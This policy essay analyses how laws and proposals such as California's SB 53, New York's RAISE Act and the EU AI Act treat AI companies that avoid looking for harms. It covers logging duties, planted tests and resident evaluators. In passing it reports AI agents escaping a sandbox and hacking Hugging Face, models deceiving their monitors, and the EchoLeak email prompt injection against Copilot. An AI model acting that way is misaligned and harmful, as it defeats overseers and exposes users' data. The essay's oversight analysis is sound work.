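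Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees brought 41 percent of the frauds to light in health care, where those who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but a gap that large suggests that the reward encourages employees to report fraud.

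Rewards may also prevent fraud. Since 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid informants between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already covered by similar state laws, and estimated that accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied the internal hotlines of more than 900 American public companies and found that companies whose employees used the hotline more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements. Many lawyers would expect the opposite, since internal complaints can become evidence against the company. Well-run companies may have both trusting employees and fewer legal problems, so the hotlines may explain only part of the difference. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that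 records of problems mostly hurt the companies that keep them.

In the earlier example, a reward for informants raises the chance that someone will trace a harm to the company without its cooperation, which makes ignorance less valuable. If nobody at the chatbot company had looked for dangerous users, an engineer there could report only that the company had refused to look. A reward would help in that case only if refusing to look were illegal, because the government pays informants out of the penalties it collects.

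### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to look for bias in software that scores or screens job applicants. Before using such a tool, an employer must have had an independent auditor test it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Enforcement agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination.

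Fleischer-Black could find audits from only five companies in the law's first months (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) then had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the software.

Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and the city's rules interpret that phrase narrowly. An employer that regards its software's score as one factor among several, with no more weight than the others, can conclude that it does not need an audit. Outsiders cannot distinguish this employer from one that uses no software or one that is ignoring the law.

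Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish them. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The fine for having no audit is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a full year without an audit could cost an employer more than half a million dollars, but only if the city noticed.

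The city was unlikely to notice, because it relied mainly on complaints, and applicants rarely know what software has screened them. Its consumer protection agency received two complaints in the first two years of enforcement. New York's state comptroller published an audit of the agency's work in December 2025. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the reviews, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts.

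Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better reviews would catch more employers that ignore the law, but they would do less about those that have avoided it by deciding that their software is only advisory, unless the city also examined how recruiters use the scores.

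### What the results have in common

The rules with the best results gave companies or individuals reason to fear that an outsider would expose them. A polluter could expect an inspector, a cartel member could expect another member to confess, and a pilot could expect a controller to have seen the mistake. New York's employers had little to fear, and most published nothing. The more promising rules also protected the search or the report without excusing everything it revealed. Lenders have to correct the discrimination they find, and the EPA still collects the money a polluter saved by not complying. Pollution seems to have risen in states that excused too much.

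Researchers have more difficulty telling whether any of these rules made companies look harder for problems. If a regulator reduces penalties for companies that disclose violations, and disclosures rise from 100 to 150 a year, companies may be looking harder, disclosing more of what they already knew, or breaking the law more often because the penalties are lower. Researchers can study the companies that disclose and those that get caught, but they seldom see companies that look and keep quiet, or strategically ignorant ones that never look.

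An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided much of this problem. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They randomly assigned auditors to these plants, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

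The experiment assigned plants to the new rules at random, so better managers or a cleaner history cannot easily explain the difference. It is also the most direct evidence that it matters who chooses the reviewer. AI companies generally still choose their own outside reviewers and can limit what those reviewers examine, as OpenAI did when it asked METR and Redwood Research to study a single week of its agents' activity.

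## AI laws and proposals, judged by how they treat a firm that did not look

California, New York and the European Union now have laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and scholars and executives have proposed going further. This section compares these laws and proposals by asking whether a company that kept no records or ran no checks ends up better or worse off than one that did.

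In the earlier worked example, a company expects to pay $1.7 million a year if it looks for dangerous users and $0.4 million if it does not. A rule can narrow that gap by lowering the extra penalty for having known (K), raising the extra penalty for not having looked (F), or raising the chance that someone traces a harm to the company without its records (q₀). If a rule only punishes a company for keeping quiet about what it knows, it raises K and leaves F at zero.

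### Clocks that start when a company learns something

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services "within 15 days of discovering" it. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

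A large developer that discovers an incident and does not report it faces a fine of up to $1 million, but the reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers the incident. The law would not cover the chatbot company from the earlier example if the company had built its product on another firm's model.

SB 53 contains a weak penalty for not looking. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they identify incidents. But each company writes its own framework. A company breaks the law if it promises to scan every test run and scans only half, but it would be hard to fault if it had promised only to investigate problems as they arose. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, so a company can report less by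 assessing less.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that has never studied a danger can more easily claim good faith, but the attorney general could argue that it was unreasonable to reassure the public without checking.

The provision most likely to defeat deliberate ignorance requires large developers to let staff who work on these risks report concerns anonymously, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Executives therefore receive bad news even if they would rather not hear it. However, the channel covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of the law, so an engineer at a chatbot company could not use it to push the company to scan for violent users.

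Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. One draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not require them. Late changes also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to another legislative analysis.

According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of the law, and the state said it did not meet the reporting threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, meaning a death, an injury, or a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes deception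 during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test, which is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of its own monitors. Either way, OpenAI disclosed the incident without having to, and nobody in government can say how many similar escapes other developers have missed or not disclosed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. Pho reports that by September he was calling the choice of a narrower law a mistake.

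In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A duty to monitor would penalize developers for not looking, which the reporting deadline does not do. But OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, but not the damage the agents did to OpenAI's own systems earlier that month. OpenAI already monitors its agents, so the duty would also be a smaller burden for it than for a rival that does not.

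New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Its reporting deadline is shorter and slightly harder to avoid. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Managers who have seen the evidence therefore gain nothing by declining to call it an incident. But the developer must still have learned the facts, so the rule covers less than the one for banks, which must report what they have "reason to suspect".

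The final version of RAISE dropped a requirement for outside audits, as California's law did, and also dropped its whistleblower protections (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). According to a PolicyRisk summary, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and victims cannot sue under the Act.

Reports will go to a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department also supervises banks, so it has experience with firms that must monitor their customers. The new office can make rules, and if its powers extend far enough, it could set a minimum standard for monitoring. That would do more to reduce strategic ignorance than a shorter reporting deadline.

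Illinois has passed a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. In *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, the underlying idea is to trust companies to design their own safeguards while giving the government the means to verify their claims. The report concedes that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A state can check a company's claims, but it needs another tool when the company has made none because it never looked.

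### Europe's duties to log and monitor

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closest to making monitoring itself a duty. It uses "provider" for a company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and "deployer" only for an organisation that uses a system in its own work. The strictest duties apply to systems for listed high-risk purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing:

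- **Logging:** the system must automatically record events throughout its lifetime.
- **Retention:** providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months.
- **Monitoring:** the provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how the system performs after its release.
- **Reporting:** the provider must report a serious incident no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it, or sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure has failed.

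The reporting duty on its own would have the same flaw as California's. But a provider that keeps no logs has broken the law even if nothing went wrong, and it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. In the formula, the logging duty raises q₀, and the monitoring duty creates an F that does not depend on anyone getting hurt.

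The duties have gaps that a reluctant company could use. Providers and deployers have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so a provider can arrange for the logs to stay with its customers. The Act specifies the purposes the logs must serve but does not require a full record of what the system read and wrote. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short, since Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, about seven months later.

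The EU has also postponed the Act's high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most of the listed purposes, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

A general-purpose chatbot is not on the high-risk list, but the developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce these with fines since August 2026. Developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, and "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It gives developers five days to report a cyberattack after they become aware that their model was involved. It also tells them to look for incidents in places such as news reports, social media and research papers, so a developer that signed the code cannot just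 wait for complaints.

None of this settles how hard a company has to look. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that the EU and California both ask for risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined. The European code calls for "state of the art" methods, but there is no consensus on what those are. A company can therefore choose a method that is unlikely to find much and still say it assessed the risk. Such box-ticking is the main weakness of the European approach, and TD Bank's monitoring of Zelle shows how little a formal system can catch.

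### A presumption against companies that withhold evidence

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Once they present a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

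This penalizes hiding a record, but a company that never made one has nothing to disclose. Two other presumptions help fill this gap. A court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. According to the directive's preamble, this includes a product that lacks the logging required by EU or national law, so the AI Act's logging duty can help a victim in court once it applies. A court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult for technical reasons.

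The directive also does well on K. Liability does not depend on what the company knew, and European courts rarely award punitive damages. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, but its own failure to investigate is no defence.

If there is no penalty for having known about a risk, the company in the worked example expects to pay $0.9 million if it looks for risks and $0.4 million if it does not. It would start looking if the presumptions raised the chance of tracing a harm to it without its records from 20 percent to more than 45 percent. The presumptions may raise the chance that much for people like Adam Raine's parents, who had his conversations and could have asked a court for the company's test results. They would help less when a stranger kills someone, because the victim's family may never suspect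 the chatbot.

### Published counts that penalise detection

Another California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots and took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, each operator must report how many of these referrals it made in the previous year, and the state will publish the data.

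Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 conversations a year in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts. One detects 90 percent of them and the other 30 percent. The first company reports 9,000 referrals and the second 3,000, so journalists and customers may conclude that the safer chatbot has three times as many suicidal users. The first company could make its numbers look better by detecting fewer of these conversations.

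The law has some defences against this. An operator that fails to refer a suicidal user may have broken the law, and an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law also requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. But it sets no minimum detection rate, and outsiders will see the count without knowing what share of cases it represents. Some of its protections for children apply only to a user the operator "knows is a minor", which gives operators the same reason not to check ages as the American law on children's data does.

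### Measuring detection instead

Regulators could avoid this problem by asking companies to publish how much they examine as well as how much they find. The most useful figures would be monitoring coverage, the share of dangerous material that the system catches, the share of flags that a person reads, and how long that takes. If readers knew that the two chatbots caught 90 and 30 percent of cases, they could divide each count by its detection rate and find that both had about 10,000 cases.

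Coverage alone could easily mislead, since a company whose classifier flags almost nothing could still truthfully report 100 percent. To find out what the classifier catches, someone has to test it on cases whose answers are already known.

American airport security shows what such tests can add. In 2014, screeners found 2,212 guns in carry-on bags, a record at the time. The next year, leaked results showed that undercover government testers had got mock weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Nobody could have worked out that failure rate from the number of guns found, because nobody knew how many guns screeners had missed.

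For a chatbot, testers could open ordinary accounts, play users who are planning violence, and count how many of these conversations reach a human reviewer. At the firm in the first example, small gaps meant that a person saw only 13.5 percent of dangerous conversations. If testers planted 200 conversations there, reviewers would see about 27. Allowing for chance, the testers could put the true rate between roughly 9 and 19 percent. If the firm had also found 40 real cases that year, the total number of real cases was probably between about 210 and 430.

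Testers could check the monitoring of AI agents in a similar way, by having an agent in a closed test environment try to reach a forbidden website and seeing whether anyone responds. Neither test would need real users' data.

Planted tests have two main weaknesses. Invented conversations may not resemble real ones, particularly those of users who reveal their plans slowly over months, so the estimate could be badly wrong. A company that learns to recognise the testers' accounts can also give them special attention, so testers need to choose their own methods and timing and change them often.

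Like the inspections in the worked example, planted tests would let a regulator fine a company before anyone gets hurt. With yearly tests and no penalty for having known about a risk, a fine of just over $0.5 million would make the company look for risks. Even SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million, would allow that. With a penalty for having known, the fine would have to exceed $1.3 million, which is above the cap.

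### Extra damages for failing to investigate

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a lawsuit succeeds against a developer that had not investigated. In one version, the developer would pay more if it did not discover and disclose the harmful incident; in another, only if it had not taken reasonable measures to do so.

The choice between these two versions matters because a penalty for ignorance works only if it spares companies that looked properly and still missed a case. Suppose the extra damages are $150 million and there is no penalty for having known. If the damages apply only to a company that took no reasonable measures, looking costs $0.9 million and not looking costs $1 million, so the company looks. If they also apply to a company that looked properly and missed the case, looking costs $2.1 million, because the company's monitoring records make the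 cases it missed easier to trace. The company is then better off not looking.

Ramakrishnan also suggests extra damages for developers that do not employ competent, independent investigators. After a catastrophe, he would let victims hold officers and directors personally liable for failing to employ them. This would influence managers who ignore the company's liability because they do not pay it themselves. It would also influence managers of a company that could not afford the damages, although no director could compensate the victims of a $200 billion disaster either. The effect would be smaller if the company could insure its directors or reimburse them.

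Directors in this position would want to be able to say they had hired someone, which could again lead to box-ticking. Ramakrishnan asks for "credibly independent" investigators but explains why they are hard to find. Former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the main evaluation groups, and some of these founders probably still own shares in those companies. The groups also depend on the companies for access to their models.

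Another proposal would penalise a developer for lacking a safety precaution that at least one comparable developer used, if the precaution might have prevented a catastrophe. OpenAI scans conversations for violence, so a similar company that did not would risk a penalty. But the rule would have no effect on a danger that no developer is looking for.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough. Damages come after the harm, and the prospect of paying them can make a developer more reckless. A developer that expects a lawsuit to ruin it has little left to lose, so it may release a dangerous product in the hope of earning enough to survive. This is one reason he prefers rules that require investigation in advance.

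### Records that a company cannot choose not to keep

If every company has to document what it does about risk, none can gain by keeping no records. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish rules about what developers may build from rules about how they go about it. They argue that uncertainty about the dangers of AI may be a reason to delay the first kind, but is a reason to adopt the second kind now, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

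Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for AI regulation. Nine require documents, such as internal and independent risk assessments, plans for shutting systems down, and regular reports on how people use a system after its release. Under others, regulators would see the documents in full, the public would see a redacted version, and courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU required reports on use after release, and none provided for the comparison in court.

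The comparison is the part that most clearly penalises a company for not looking. A jury that sees a competitor's detailed monitoring reports beside a defendant's single page may conclude that the defendant was careless, which raises F. The weakness is that companies' lawyers will write the documents. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that engineers should not describe a possible defect in an email, and lawyers could likewise fill a mandatory report with harmless generalities. If the whole industry did so, a jury would learn nothing from comparing the reports.

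Casper and colleagues anticipate the objection that their 15 goals would be too much work. They reply that writing documents is less of a burden than restrictions on products, and that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it. This is convincing for OpenAI or Google, but less so for a company of ten people that runs a companion app. The proposal aims most of its rules at the most advanced systems, which spares small companies but also leaves many deployers free not to look for risks.

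Logs are harder to fill with generalities than reports are, because software writes them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies the logs an investigator would need. It uses the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices did not explain why the assistant had followed the instructions. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the prompts passed between parts of the system, the model's reasoning and its output.

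Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete records of the inputs and outputs of each part of an agent, the actions it takes through other software, and changes to the system. Incident reports would contain redacted extracts, and only investigators could request the rest. Companies would keep these records for an initial period, and longer if an investigation required it or the agent did risky work such as handling money.

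Such a rule would raise q₀, but the retention terms could undo much of the effect. Ezell and colleagues offer as a model Anthropic's practice at the time of deleting conversations after 30 days but keeping detected violations for up to two years. A company with no classifier would detect no violations, so all its evidence would be gone within a month. The Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after OpenAI banned the killer's first account, well past a 30-day limit. To remove the advantage of not looking, a law would have to set a minimum retention period that applies whether or not the company flagged anything.

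A long minimum retention period would seriously reduce privacy, since almost all the stored conversations would be harmless. Lawmakers could limit the damage by requiring long retention only for agents that can act on other people's systems, or by having companies encrypt older records and give an outside body the key. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible for customers with zero retention, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse.

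### Safe harbours

Lawmakers could also reward companies that look for risks. A safe harbour for reporting would reduce penalties for a company that monitored properly, reported what it found in time and corrected it. SB 53 has a small element of this, because it exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which makes reporting less embarrassing.

Without a penalty for not looking, a reward for looking would have to be very large. The company in the worked example would look only if its total liability for each traced case fell below $37.5 million. Each case causes $100 million of harm, so victims would go uncompensated for more than $62 million of it. Like polluters in states with sweeping immunity, the company would also have little reason to prevent the harm that remains.

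A safe harbour can also excuse inaction. If it protects any company that files a report, a company could report a dangerous user and leave the account open. It would also have a reason to report everything, as banks do, and to send the police thousands of harmless conversations. A better rule would protect companies when they search for risks, as the EU's Digital Services Act does, and keep them responsible for how they act on what they find. To prevent excessive reporting, the law could require companies to give regulators totals and detection rates, and to report named users only for specific, credible threats.

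### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in November 2026 that would place evaluators inside the leading AI laboratories, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. An evaluator working on site could ask for a log nobody had planned to examine, or notice that a monitoring tool had been off for a month.

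In outside reviews so far, companies have decided what reviewers could see. Resident evaluators would address this weakness, and they would help most if they could choose their own samples and report to the government without the company's approval. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that the company should not select or pay them either.

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see things as the company does, especially if they hope to work there. Bank examiners had long-standing access to TD Bank and still relied on what its managers told them. Evaluators who could open any record could also read users' private conversations. Placing evaluators inside companies would be too expensive for most of them, so the scheme would leave out thousands of smaller deployers.

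### Why some rules need to be combined

In the worked example, several of these measures fail on their own but succeed in pairs. The table is based on the assumptions that mandatory logs make a harm equally easy to trace whether or not the company does its own monitoring, and that a company that looks for risks passes its annual test.

| Rule | Cost of looking | Cost of not looking | Does the company look? |
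|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to report incidents once discovered | $1.7m | $0.4m | No |
| $150m in extra damages for taking no reasonable measures | $1.7m | $1.0m | No |
| Mandatory logs | $1.7m | $1.6m | No |
| Annual planted tests with a $1m fine | $1.7m | $1.4m | No |
| A safe harbour that removes the penalty for having known and halves compensation | $0.5m | $0.4m | No |
| Mandatory logs and the extra damages | $1.7m | $4.0m | Yes |
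| Mandatory logs and the tests | $1.7m | $2.6m | Yes |
| The tests, with no penalty for having known | $0.9m | $1.4m | Yes |

The first row is generous to reporting duties, since it leaves out any fine for discovering an incident and failing to report it.

Mandatory logs and extra damages work better together because a court can impose the damages only if someone traces the harm. To make the company look, the extra damages would have to exceed $325 million without mandatory logs, but only $6.25 million with the logs. If the logs worked less well and raised the chance of tracing a harm to only 50 percent, the extra damages would have to exceed $70 million.

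With planted tests, testers can discover that a company is not looking without waiting for a victim or reading anyone's conversations. But the tests cover only the dangers that testers thought of. Logs let investigators look back after a harm that nobody expected, as Anthropic did when it searched its old test runs. A company subject to only one of these measures could get around it, either by tuning its system to pass the tests or by storing logs it never reads.

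Monitoring is also harder for a small company to afford. In the example, it costs $0.1 million a year, which is trivial for OpenAI but could be a developer's salary at a start-up. Exempting small companies would be simple, but a dangerous product could then go unmonitored as long as its maker stayed small. Regulators could instead scale the duty to the number of users and the system's capabilities, and let small companies use a detection service run by the developer whose model they rent. The same planted tests would work on a shared service, and one round of testing could cover every company that used it.
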